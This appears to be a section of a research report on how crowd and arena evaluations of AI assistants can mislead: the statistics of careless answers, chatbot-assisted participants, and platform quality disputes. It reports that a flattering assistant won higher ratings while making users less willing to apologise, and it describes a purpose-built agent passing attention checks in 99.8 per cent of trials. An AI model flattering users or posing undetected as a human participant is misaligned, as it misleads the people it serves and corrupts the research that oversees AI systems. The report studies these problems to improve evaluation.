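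Participants still preferred the flattering version, as in the live study. They rated its reply about 0.6 points higher for quality (about 0.5 in the live study), and in both studies they rated their likelihood of using it again 13 per cent higher.

Asking participants directly whether the assistant was fair might not have helped. Some described the flattering version as "objective" or said it gave an "honest assessment", and such remarks were about as common as they were for the disagreeing version. The flattering version was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider how they might see it. Such an omission is hard to notice, particularly for someone pleased with the answer.

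The extent of the harm is less certain. In the live study, nobody had established who was at fault, so some of the participants who felt less inclined to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The Reddit experiment has an outside verdict on who was at fault, but it is only the opinion of another crowd. Still, the results show that a high quality rating is not evidence that an assistant gives sound personal advice.

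### Votes, length and style

Public voting arenas collect similar opinions on a much larger scale. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, anybody can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The voters are volunteers, so an arena isn't strictly a crowd evaluation, but they face the same difficulty as paid participants. *Testing the Testers* (Andrés, Fedorov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site had gathered more than 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, and that its voters agreed with experts 72 to 83 per cent of the time.

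With two equally popular options, people would agree half the time by chance. Correcting those figures for this gives about 0.44 to 0.66, which is respectable for general quality. But the figures don't measure how often voters and experts agree about safety, and experts who see only the same two answers as voters may be misled by the same things. Wen and colleagues point out that arena voters are untrained and anonymous and often spend as little as a minute on a vote. They also cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers because they were assertive, flattering or long.

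The BlenderBot comparison suggests how strongly participants can prefer longer replies, since two of the bots differed only in their minimum reply length. When participants compared them side by side, as arena voters do, the one with longer replies won 73 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on the question and method. This preference was not all bias, because participants who chose the longer replies often said that they were more detailed, and the replies must sometimes have been.

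An arena's operators can estimate how much length contributes to a model's rank. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual statistical model of such votes, assigns each AI model a strength *s*, and the probability that A beats B is 1/(1 + e^−(*s*A − *s*B)). The operators can add a term for the difference in length between the two answers and see how much of A's lead remains. They can do the same for headings, bullet points or a confident tone. But a warning about a drug interaction also makes an answer longer, so adjusting for length may remove credit for real safety as well as for padding. Adjusting for style also cannot reveal a false statement that voters failed to notice.

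Replacing the voters with an LLM judge doesn't necessarily help. Andrés and colleagues list several known biases in such judges, including preferences for longer answers regardless of quality and for whichever answer comes first.

### When to ask people and when to measure

Despite these limits, participants know better than any expert or LLM judge whether a reply insulted, frightened or confused them. Some claims, such as that people find an assistant respectful, can only be supported by asking people. Developers who make such claims should ask the kinds of people who will use the assistant, because groups differ in what offends them.

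Participants can say whether an explanation felt clear, but people sometimes think they have understood an explanation when they haven't. For example, to find out whether an explanation of a medicine's dose was clear enough to be safe, the researcher should ask participants what dose they would take.

As a working rule, ratings are poor evidence about harms that an assistant can do while leaving the person satisfied. People notice insults that matter to them, so their ratings are good evidence about insults. But they can still give top marks to an assistant that flatters them, gives them false information, manipulates them or makes them dependent. For those harms, the developer has to measure something other than approval, such as whether the answer was true, how people's decisions compared with those of a randomly assigned group, or how much they still relied on the assistant weeks later.

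A complaint about such harms is a reason to investigate, but a lack of complaints doesn't show that the harms are absent. If a developer wants to rely on a lack of complaints, the study should include some replies with known faults, about as hard to spot as the real ones, and report how many the participants caught. If participants catch only half of the harmful cases, the upper limit on the rate of harm for 800 conversations without a report of harm doubles from 0.37 to about 0.75 per cent.

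## Participants who let a chatbot answer, and software that poses as a participant

Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved many wrong answers, but they judged the answers themselves. A participant working at home can paste the question into ChatGPT and submit its answer. This is an AI-assisted response, an answer that a person produced wholly or partly with a chatbot. An autonomous agent is software that completes the whole study with no human answering. Good evidence shows that some participants use chatbots, but the best-known work on agents shows only that they could get through a study unnoticed.

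### Asking participants

The easiest way to estimate how many participants use chatbots is to ask them. In July 2026, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues asked 504 people on Prolific, and about 11 per cent said they had at some time used an AI tool to help complete a study there (*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, 2026).

Participants who used a chatbot may deny it to protect their pay. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, asked 720 people on Prolific to summarise scientific abstracts. Of 31 people whose behaviour strongly suggested they had used a chatbot, only 11 admitted it. Other participants say they used one when they did not. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed people about drones and privacy, and 39 per cent of their first MTurk group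 said they had used AI. Xu and Malkin suspect that some of these people were choosing answers at random.

A list experiment lets people admit something without revealing it to the researcher. Sehgal and colleagues gave another 1,996 people short lists of statements, such as that they had started a Prolific study in the past month but chosen not to submit it, and asked only how many were true. Some people's lists included an extra statement about using AI. Because the lists were otherwise the same, the difference in the average number of true statements estimates the share of people who had used AI. The estimate was about 14 per cent, not significantly different from the direct answers.

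The disadvantage is that the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 10 to 19 per cent even with nearly 2,000 people. Both questions also covered any use of AI during a person's time on Prolific, including use that a study allowed, so we can't tell from the answers how many participants in a particular study used AI.

### Correcting a detector's count

To find AI use in a particular study, researchers can run the participants' writing through a text classifier, a program that estimates whether a passage came from a language model. Classifiers flag some people who wrote their own answers and miss some who didn't, so the share of people flagged differs from the share who used AI. If researchers know how often each error happens, they can correct for it:

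true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 12 per cent of participants, and that it flags 80 per cent of those who used AI and 8 per cent of those who wrote unaided. The true rate of AI use is then (0.12 − 0.08) / (0.80 − 0.08), or about 5.6 per cent. Out of 1,000 participants, about 56 used AI, and the detector flags about 45 of them. It also flags about 75 of the 944 who wrote unaided, so more than six in ten of the people it flags did not use AI.

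The correction depends heavily on the error rates. If the false positive rate were 5 per cent instead of 8, the same 12 per cent flagged would imply a true rate of 9.3 per cent. If it were 11 per cent, the true rate would be 1.4 per cent.

The best-known early estimate comes from *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), for which the researchers paid people on MTurk in June 2023 to summarise medical abstracts. A commercial detector identified only six of ten test summaries made with ChatGPT, so the researchers trained their own classifier on ChatGPT summaries and on summaries by people who had done the same task years earlier. It labelled 21 of the 46 new summaries as AI-written, or 15 with a stricter cut-off, which gives the often-quoted range of 33 to 46 per cent. A few weeks later, the same method flagged 33.3 per cent of 161 summaries on Prolific,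 or 35.4 per cent after correcting for the classifier's errors. These figures are now dated, and they describe a task that the researchers chose because it is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot.

Developers of newer detectors report much lower error rates. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, used one with reported rates of about 0.004 per cent for false positives and 0.34 per cent for missed cases. It flagged 92 of their 1,500 participants, or 6.1 per cent, and correcting for these errors changes almost nothing. But it flagged 0.7 per cent of participants who wrote fewer than 50 words and 18.7 per cent of those who wrote more than 200. People who use chatbots may submit longer texts, or the detector may miss AI writing in short ones, in which case 6.1 per cent is too low.

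### Recording keystrokes and pasting

A survey page can record what participants type, copy and paste. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin gave the same five-minute survey to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on MTurk. They flagged anyone who had copied a passage of at least ten words from the survey and pasted in one from elsewhere, had pasted something for every open question, or had admitted using AI. They flagged 8 per cent of the Prolific participants and 83.7 per cent of the MTurk participants.

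Both samples are small. The Prolific figure represents four people, so the true rate could be from about 2 to 19 per cent. On MTurk, two-fifths of the participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or were the same person. Still, the difference between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance. In *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research*, Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher (2024) similarly found that MTurk workers reported using AI much more often than workers on Prolific or Clickworker, another crowd-work platform.

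Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, used keystroke records to check the answers of 928 people in three Prolific studies. They looked for pasted text and for answers with far more characters than keystrokes, then checked each flagged answer by hand to see whether the person could have typed it. About 9 per cent of participants had submitted something they apparently had not typed, despite measures to deter them. Some of these people may have had help from another person instead of a chatbot.

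Pasting alone is weak evidence that a participant used a chatbot. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions", but in its detailed example, 45 per cent is the share of people in a pilot study who copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Some of their answers were obviously AI-written, but others may have come from people who copied the question to look up a word. In the 2023 MTurk study, 41 of the 46 summaries involved pasting, often of phrases from the original abstract. The classifier labelled 26 of those 41 as human-written, even at its strict setting.

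Keystroke records also can't show that a participant read a chatbot's answer on a phone and retyped it, or asked a chatbot which button to click.

### Matching chat histories with study records

Sehgal and colleagues got closest to observing the behaviour directly. They asked Prolific participants who used ChatGPT at least once a week, and who had given their chat histories to an earlier study, to share their Prolific records as well. The researchers could then see what 408 people had asked ChatGPT while a study was open. The records covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026.

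In 12,564 of these submissions, the person sent ChatGPT at least one message during the study. A language model classified the exchanges and found that ChatGPT had supplied at least part of an answer in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00 per cent of the total. One of the researchers labelled 100 of the 12,564 by hand and agreed with the model on 88. Even if every message sent during a study had been a request for help, the rate would have been only 1.8 per cent.

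Chatbot use was very uneven, with 21 people, 5 per cent of the group, accounting for 64.1 per cent of the assisted submissions. About 68 per cent of the group had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 13.5 per cent had done so in 2 per cent or more of their submissions. The group averaged about 1,750 submissions each, so even someone who used a chatbot in one study in a thousand would probably have done so at least once.

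The 1 per cent figure could be too high or too low. The researchers selected regular ChatGPT users, which probably raised it. But three-quarters of the group also used other AI services, and the researchers did not have those histories. The total also includes studies that people abandoned or were screened out of, where they may have had little to answer.

A bigger concern is that anyone who habitually gives their studies to a chatbot has a good reason to refuse to take part. Of 2,884 eligible people, 767 donated their chat histories, and 425 of those later shared their Prolific records. People who withheld their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who shared them, but that comparison includes only people who had already donated their chats. Even if the true rate were triple the reported figure, 97 submissions in 100 would be unassisted.

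### Why the estimates range from 1 to 84 per cent

| Source | Platform and date | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | MTurk, June 2023 | Text classifier, 46 summaries | 33–46% of summaries |
| *Prevalence and Prevention* | Prolific, 2023 | Text classifier, 161 summaries | 33–35% of summaries |
| Asher and colleagues | Prolific, 2025 | Keystroke records, 928 people | About 9% of people |
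| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, 2025 | Paste records and self-report, 50 people | 8% of people |
| Xu and Malkin | MTurk, 2025 | Paste records and self-report, 49 people | 83.7% of people |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Prolific, July 2026 | Text classifier, 1,500 people | 6.1% of people |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, 2022–2026 | Chat histories, 408 people | 1.00% of submissions |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, July 2026 | Self-report / list experiment, 2,500 people | 11% / 14% of people, ever |

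*Estimates of how often participants use AI. The last row counts people who had ever used it on a Prolific study. The other rows count use in particular studies or submissions.*

Much of the variation comes from the platform and the task. MTurk has the highest figure, and the 2023 estimates come from summarising tasks. Sehgal and colleagues averaged over all kinds of tasks on Prolific, including many studies where a chatbot would save little effort. They found no change in the rate over more than three years, so the lower recent figures on Prolific don't necessarily mean people have become more honest.

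The 1 per cent figure may not apply to a crowd evaluation of an assistant. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, people were more likely to use ChatGPT on longer and better-paid tasks. This doesn't prove that length or pay causes AI use, because better-paid tasks may also involve more writing. But conversation studies are often longer and better paid, and they require a lot of typing. In Cheng and colleagues' study of quarrels, for instance, participants wrote eight messages in a survey that took about 20 minutes. Xu and Malkin found slightly less AI use in a ten-minute survey than in their five-minute one, but the difference was one person against four.

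Rauchfleisch and Jungherr provide the clearest direct measurement from a conversation study. Their participants, recruited on Prolific, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for a government policy. The 92 participants who were flagged (6.1 per cent) had all passed a writing test and attention screening beforehand, and 79 of them had AI-written text in their messages to the chatbot.

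*When AI Gives Advice* (2025), a study in which participants compared advice from AI and from people, provides a weaker measurement. The researchers ran ten random batches of 40 written comments through a detector, which classified nine batches as human and scored the tenth as 80.5 per cent AI. This is hard to compare with the other figures because a score for a whole batch doesn't show how many people used a chatbot.

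For a conversation study on Prolific, something like 5 to 10 per cent is therefore a more sensible starting assumption than 1 per cent.

### What AI help does to an evaluation

If a participant has a chatbot write their messages, the conversation is between two language models. The assistant may never receive the confused or angry messages that could have led to a bad reply. The participant may also skim the conversation and then answer questions about how it affected them.

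Participants who let a chatbot answer for them usually make an effect look smaller. Suppose an assistant makes people one point more certain that they were right in a quarrel, but has no effect on the answers of those who use a chatbot. The study will find an average effect of 0.94 points if 6 per cent of participants use one, and 0.16 points if 84 per cent do. Asher and colleagues estimate from simulations that the level of AI use they found could shrink effects by 10 per cent and require up to 30 per cent more participants. Like random answering, this error favours a developer who wants to show that a new assistant is no more manipulative than the old one.

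Excluding the participants the detector had flagged changed Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results only slightly. They tested whether warning people about the chatbot's aim made it less persuasive. The warning reduced its influence by 6.8 points on a 100-point scale with everyone included, and by 7.2 points without the flagged participants. That change is in the expected direction but small enough to be due to chance. A simple "AI-generated" label still made practically no difference after the exclusions.

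AI help can also create a false effect. If a chatbot fills in the questionnaire based on a manipulative conversation, its answers might show a change of mind that nobody experienced. Sehgal and colleagues cite one projection in which a 4.4 per cent rate of AI assistance inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points.

The error is more predictable in tests of skill, where the people Asher and colleagues flagged outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. If a developer tested whether users notice an assistant's mistakes, participants who consulted a second chatbot would catch more of them than ordinary users would, and the assistant would look safer to rely on than it is.

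Chatbots can supply ratings as well as text. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 53 per cent of assisted submissions involved help with a choice, a rating or another closed-ended answer. In 55 per cent, ChatGPT supplied something subjective or personal, such as an attitude or an evaluation. A text classifier can't detect that a chatbot chose a rating, and Prolific's optional detector for AI-assisted answers covers only open questions.

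Developers sometimes use participants' ratings to check an LLM judge. If some of those ratings came from a model similar to the judge, the measured agreement will be higher than the judge's actual agreement with people.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to check ratings without knowing the right answers. The researcher has a language model rate the same items, then tests whether participants' ratings still resemble one another after accounting for the model's ratings. If the model calls ten replies safe and two participants object to the same three, they have probably noticed something the model missed. Participants who copied the model's ratings would have no such shared disagreements with it. The method worked on existing crowdsourced datasets. It would suit studies where many people judge the same transcripts,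 but it would be hard to use when every participant has a different conversation.

It is less clear whether people who use chatbots give more favourable ratings. In Xu and Malkin's survey, people flagged for AI use were more comfortable with drones filming them in private places such as bedrooms, and less supportive of strict data rules. These answers may have come from a chatbot, but many of the flagged people had probably used AI for the writing and clicked carelessly through the rest. Only 67 per cent of them passed a comprehension question, compared with 91 per cent of the others, even though every chatbot the researchers tried answered it correctly.

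Chatbot use also makes written explanations more alike. When Xu and Malkin asked how drone operators should handle personal data, the flagged answers typically covered four themes and the others covered one. Yet the flagged answers resembled one another more closely, and only 11 per cent of them included a request to delete the data, against 30 per cent of the others. In the Prolific summarising study, too, AI-written texts were more uniform than human ones. Developers often read participants' comments to find problems that the rating scales didn't cover. A chatbot hasn't had the participant's experience, so it will probably write reasonable general remarks and leave out the unusual complaint that might have revealed a new harm.

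### Could agents take part unnoticed?

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an autonomous agent that passed standard attention checks in 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials. Researchers can therefore no longer treat a passed attention check as evidence that a person answered. Westwood acknowledges that the extent of AI fraud is unknown, since he tested what an agent can do and did not look for agents among the participants in real studies.

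Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey is much easier than operating as a fake participant on a platform. Someone can simply give an agent a link to one questionnaire. To earn money regularly without human involvement, the agent would need an account with a believable history and would have to get past the platform's identity, device and behaviour checks over many studies. Westwood did not test whether an agent could do this. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that he withheld the agent's code, so nobody else can check the result.

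A similar dispute followed over experiments that measure reaction times. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) suggested that odd timing patterns in one of their Prolific datasets might come from bots. Chetverikov (2026) replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that unusual response times do not imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted that their markers could not establish that bots were present, but they kept their general warning and published videos of bots completing three typical experiments. Like Westwood, they showed that agents could complete online studies, without showing that agents were already doing so.

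The main evidence that agents are rare comes from people with a stake in the answer. A study led by Andrew Gordon, who works for Prolific, put suspected agents at around 16 per cent on MTurk and at most 1 per cent on other platforms. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study and built the detector, and the study's authors include two Prolific employees and a former adviser. Gordon and Rothschild, a former Prolific adviser, co-wrote *Reply to Westwood*, which discloses both ties and says that *PNAS* rejected it. They also worked on *Prevalence and Prevention*, which the reply cites as evidence that researchers already have good methods for dealing with AI-assisted responses.

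Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders could not verify Gordon's results because Prolific had not made the detector available to them. Gordon answered that in a test the detector had caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With only 124 people, though, the false positive rate could be as high as about 2.4 per cent, so a count of 1 per cent might consist entirely of false alarms. The test also doesn't show how well the detector catches kinds of agent that Prolific hadn't tried.

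Rothschild and colleagues are right that nobody has shown agents to be common on the better platforms. But their reassurance depends partly on defences that outsiders can't test, and outsiders can't test Westwood's agent either. Gordon himself told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

Ordinary commercial agents rarely concealed their use when Xu and Malkin tried them on their survey in February 2026. Google's Gemini refused to complete the survey in all 90 attempts. Anthropic's Claude and Perplexity's agent often completed it, but they almost always reported using an AI tool when the survey asked which ones had been used. Newer products may behave differently, and Westwood's results show that a purpose-built agent can be much harder to detect.

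### Which countermeasures work

Asking people not to use AI is easy, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific to agree to answer without AI and flagged none of them, compared with four out of 50 without the request, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the larger summarising experiment, the vague request to "do your best to summarize the abstract in your own words" had no significant effect. Combining a direct request with showing the text as an image, so that people could not copy it, cut estimated AI use from 27.6 to 15.9 per cent. People who received a direct request kept fewer of the abstract's important keywords, so their summaries may have been worse.

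Asking for answers without AI may do more to stop agents. When Xu and Malkin did this in their survey, Claude refused in all 30 attempts and Perplexity's agent completed only seven of 30.

Participants risk little by ignoring the request. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, researchers approved 99.6 per cent of assisted submissions, about the same share as for unassisted ones. Where the study's instructions had explicitly banned AI, researchers made a payment decision on 60 assisted submissions and approved them all.

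Stopping participants from pasting text makes a chatbot less convenient to use, but on MTurk it led to worse answers. When Xu and Malkin tried it with 51 people, 29 per cent gave useless answers to open questions, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Another 14 per cent had no keystroke data, which suggests that they had altered or disabled the page's scripts. The researchers still suspected at least 27.5 per cent of using AI. They think blocking might work better on other platforms, but they recommend allowing pasting and recording it, because it is one of the best clues that someone has used a chatbot.

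Recording keystrokes and pasted text is probably the most useful measure a research team can take by itself. The team has to tell participants about it and decide in advance what counts as suspicious. Many researchers rely on weaker signs, such as unusually fast completion. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 44 of whom had noticed AI use in their own crowdsourced data. Of those 44, 28 had taken fast completion as a sign. But speed is an unreliable guide. People who admitted using AI in the summarising experiment were faster, while those flagged by Xu and Malkin tended to take longer than the others, though not significantly.

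Reading participants' explanations can also help. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected a large set of people's preferences between AI answers, asked for a written reason for 28 per cent of the choices. It removed people who repeatedly gave poor reasons or seemed to have used AI to write them. This would not catch someone who let a chatbot choose and then explained the choice in their own words.

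However participants are flagged, excluding them after the conversation can bias the comparison if one version of the assistant leads more people to turn to a chatbot. Excluding dropouts can cause a similar bias. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr handled this well by keeping everyone in the main analysis and separately reporting the results without the flagged participants.

Because a few people account for most of the AI use, identifying them could help more than checking each answer. Without the 21 heaviest users, the rate of AI use in Sehgal and colleagues' data would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.40 per cent. They recommend that platforms combine signs of AI use across many studies, since a pattern that looks innocent in one study may look suspicious when it recurs.

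The usual approval-rate filter can't screen out people who answer with a chatbot. Xu and Malkin admitted only people with approval rates above 98 per cent, but still flagged more than four-fifths of those on MTurk. If researchers approve nearly all assisted work, a person can use a chatbot constantly and keep an excellent record. Platforms would need better information, such as keystroke data and reports from researchers, and a way for people to challenge false accusations.

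Platforms are better placed to do this than research teams, which see only their own data. But leaving it to them would make developers more dependent on companies whose checks they can't inspect. *A Crisis of Unverifiable Data*, which documents irregularities in data from Prolific, warns against leaving the integrity of a study to even the most reputable platform. A developer who relies on a platform's vetting should still collect keystroke records and report how the results change without the flagged participants.

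## Attention, pay and the direction of the error

Even without using a chatbot to answer, some participants skim the conversation and click through the questions afterwards. This is careless responding, which means answering with too little attention for the answers to be informative. It usually makes two assistants look more alike than they are, which favours the worse one, but it can also make a very rare harm look common.

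### Why a flat fee rewards speed

Cheng and colleagues paid $4 for their 20-minute survey about quarrels, or $12 an hour. A participant who rushed through it in ten minutes would have earned $24 an hour and could have started another study sooner. Under a flat fee, participants who take more care spend more time for the same pay.

In a chat study, someone trying to save time will probably send very short messages, stop after the required number of turns and give every question the same rating. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tried to prevent this in *ChatBench*, where people on Prolific answered exam questions with a chatbot's help. Participants couldn't move on without sending a message, and the researchers warned that they would flag conversations consisting only of "hi". Such rules set a minimum length, but five one-word messages still give an assistant little opportunity to flatter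 or manipulate anyone, so it may look safer than it is.

Short conversations aren't always a sign of carelessness, though. In the *ChatBench* pilots, most participants found the college mathematics too hard and tended to accept the model's first answer without much discussion. Many real users may do the same. Excluding everyone with a short conversation could therefore remove the people most likely to act on a wrong answer.

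Approval ratings discourage very bad work, because researchers can reject a submission and participants with too many rejections lose access to other studies. But participants only have to look careful enough to be paid. *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research* (Peer, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) found that the median self-reported approval rating in 2020 was 98 per cent on both MTurk and Prolific, so a high rating did little to distinguish careful participants from careless ones.

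A bonus for correct answers gives people a reason to slow down, but researchers can't offer one for questions that have no correct answer, such as whether an assistant made the person uncomfortable. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 crowd studies, published up to 2023, of people making decisions with AI help. Of the 88 that described their pay, 47 combined base pay with a bonus and 41 mentioned only base pay. Researchers usually gave no reason for the amount they chose.

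Small bonuses may not make participants much more attentive. Chang and colleagues paid $5 plus ten cents for each correct answer. To someone who can earn $12 an hour elsewhere, ten cents is worth 30 seconds, so a participant who needs two more minutes to check the chatbot's algebra would do better financially to accept its answer. The researchers ran one pilot with the bonus and another without. Conversations were slightly longer with the bonus, but the results changed little. This is weak evidence that pay doesn't matter, because the pilots were run separately and had only 60 and 100 people. With samples that small, a difference would have to be nearly half a standard deviation to be detected reliably.

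Bonuses can also encourage cheating. Peer and colleagues paid ten cents or ten pence for each number puzzle that participants said they had solved, but the last puzzle had no solution. About 45 per cent of MTurk participants and 16 per cent of Prolific participants claimed to have solved it. A bonus should therefore depend on answers the researcher can check.

One way to do this is to hide questions with known answers among the real ones and pay a bonus to people who do well on them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models this arrangement for people who label AI training data. The error in an ordinary statistical test falls exponentially as the number of checked answers, *n*, increases, but when annotators adjust their effort to the test, the error falls only at a rate of 1/√(*n* log *n*). At that rate, going from 100 checked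 answers to 400 would cut the error by a little more than half. A likely reason is that people who want the bonus work just hard enough to pass, which makes them difficult to distinguish from people who work a little harder.

### Carelessness varies by platform

In the largest recent comparison of platforms, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 conditions across 10 platforms and assessed the humans among them on seven measures of quality. Direct panels, whose operators recruit their own participants, outperformed hybrid platforms on nearly every measure. Hybrid platforms in turn outperformed marketplaces, which combine people from many suppliers. The difference between types of platform was several times larger than the effect of autonomous agents or AI-assisted responses.

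The result suits Prolific, which recruits its own participants, funded the study and employs two of its authors, including Gordon. In an open letter, its chief executive used the findings to argue that cheap participants are a false economy. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026) puts the cost of a respondent who met a 90 per cent quality threshold at $8.26 on direct panels and $74.43 on marketplaces. If few marketplace respondents reach 90 per cent, each one who does becomes very expensive, so a lower threshold would probably narrow this ninefold gap.

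The comparison with agents is also less certain than the ranking of platforms. Gordon and colleagues found hardly any agents outside MTurk, but *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) found that 6 to 41 per cent of respondents failed tests for AI, depending on the platform.

An earlier dispute shows why the choice of settings matters. When Peer and colleagues compared five sources of participants in September 2020, 69 per cent of people on Prolific passed both attention checks, compared with about 46 per cent on MTurk and 22 per cent on two commercial panels. Three of the five authors worked for Prolific. CloudResearch, a rival that supplies MTurk workers, complained about an early version of the paper because the researchers had switched off CloudResearch's quality tools.

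The published paper includes a second study, from March 2021, with those tools switched on. CloudResearch participants scored 5.78 out of 7 for overall quality and Prolific participants scored 5.87. The difference was not significant, so the complaint was largely justified. MTurk participants recruited without CloudResearch scored only 4.55, even though they needed approval ratings of at least 95 per cent to take part.

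In *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023), Prolific and CloudResearch again did better than MTurk. These comparisons make the broad ranking fairly believable, even though Prolific has a stake in it. But they all concern surveys and short tasks, and people who read survey questions carefully may still lose interest during a long chat.

### What Pew's screening methods removed

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested ways of removing "bogus respondents", who make no effort to answer truthfully and only want the reward. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a survey of 11,114 American adults in November 2024. The sample came from a marketplace, so it probably contained more careless people than a good direct panel would.

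The first method used four trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Six per cent of respondents said they used Fizzypress, an invented social network, and 9 per cent said they had received money in 2023 from a railway agency that closed in 1920. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 8 per cent said they had served on a rare type of icebreaker. The second method was CloudResearch's automated prescreening, which looks for signs such as irrelevant written answers and a habit of saying yes. For the third, Pew asked respondents for their names and addresses and kept only those it could find in a database of registered voters.

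| Screening method | Respondents removed | Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | Gave a problematic written answer | Average advantage of being listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 12% | 7 points |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 7% | 3 points |
| Prescreening | 48% | 2% | 5% | 4 points |
| Voter database | 64% | 12% | Almost unchanged | 9 points |

*What remained after each method in Pew's survey. The last column shows how much more often people chose an answer when it came first instead of last, averaged over 13 questions.*

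Matching people to the voter database made the problem worse, because it removed many careful people who didn't want to give a stranger their address. Among those who refused to give it, 3 per cent said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12 per cent of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents gave details that matched a voter record, though the details may not have been their own.

The trap questions look the most efficient, since they removed far fewer people than prescreening for a similar improvement. Part of that improvement is automatic, because removing people who say yes to a trap question also reduces the number who say yes to everything. But the traps also roughly halved the advantage of being listed first, which is more convincing evidence that they removed careless people.

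Bogus respondents sometimes favoured one answer. Those who gave problematic written answers favoured Donald Trump over Kamala Harris by 29 points, whichever name came first. In an earlier Pew study with a question about the 2020 election, people who said yes to nearly everything favoured Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points. Mercer suggests that many simply named the winner. In the 2024 survey, about 2 per cent of the written answers to a question about what politicians should know were generic praise, such as "Excellent quality". People who answer like that will probably praise any assistant they are asked about, including an unsafe one.

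### Random answers hide a real difference

Suppose researchers randomly assign participants to one of two assistants and ask whether it pressured them. A share *p* of each group answers at random and says yes at a rate *c*. Among careful participants, the rates are *a* for the new assistant and *b* for the old one. The measured rates are then

new assistant: (1 − *p*)*a* + *pc*

old assistant: (1 − *p*)*b* + *pc*

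Subtracting the second from the first cancels the random answers, but it leaves only part of the true difference, *D* = *a* − *b*:

measured difference = (1 − *p*)*D*

If 30 per cent of people answer at random, a true gap of 10 percentage points shrinks to 7. For example, if careful participants report pressure 30 per cent of the time with the new assistant and 20 per cent with the old one, and careless participants report it half the time with either, the measured rates are 36 and 29 per cent. Both assistants look worse than they are.

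The smaller gap is also easier to miss. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference has only about a 50% chance of detecting a 7-point one, and would need about twice as many participants to bring that back up to 80%.

More participants don't help if the developer wants to show that the new assistant is no worse. Suppose the developer decides in advance to accept anything less than 8 points worse. The new assistant is 10 points worse and should fail, but the study measures a gap of 7 because 30 per cent of participants answer at random. With a large enough sample, the study would estimate that gap precisely, and the assistant would pass. If the developer has good evidence that 30 per cent answer at random, the limit should be 70 per cent of 8, or 5.6 points.

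Thirty per cent is a pessimistic figure for a good platform. Justin Sulik, a researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, expects 5 to 10 per cent of online data to be junk, depending on the platform. That much junk would shrink a 10-point gap to between 9 and 9.5 points, which matters only if the result is close to the limit.

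The formula also assumes that the same share of participants is careless with each assistant. Suppose both assistants pressure 20 per cent of people, but one writes such long replies that 30 per cent of its participants stop reading, compared with 10 per cent for the other. If careless people again say yes half the time, the measured rates are 29 and 23 per cent, so the long-winded assistant looks six points worse even though both pressure people equally often.

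### Careless answers can invent a rare harm

When a developer wants to show that a harm is rare, there may be no second group to cancel out the careless answers. Let *r* be the true rate of the harm and *q* the rate at which careless participants report it. The measured rate is

(1 − *p*)*r* + *pq*

Suppose an assistant threatens its user in 0.1 per cent of conversations, 5 per cent of participants are careless, and half of those tick "yes" when asked whether it threatened them. The measured rate would be about 2.6 per cent, or 26 times the true one. In 1,000 conversations, careful participants would report about one threat and careless ones about 25. Even if only 1 per cent of participants were careless, the measured rate would be about six times the true one.

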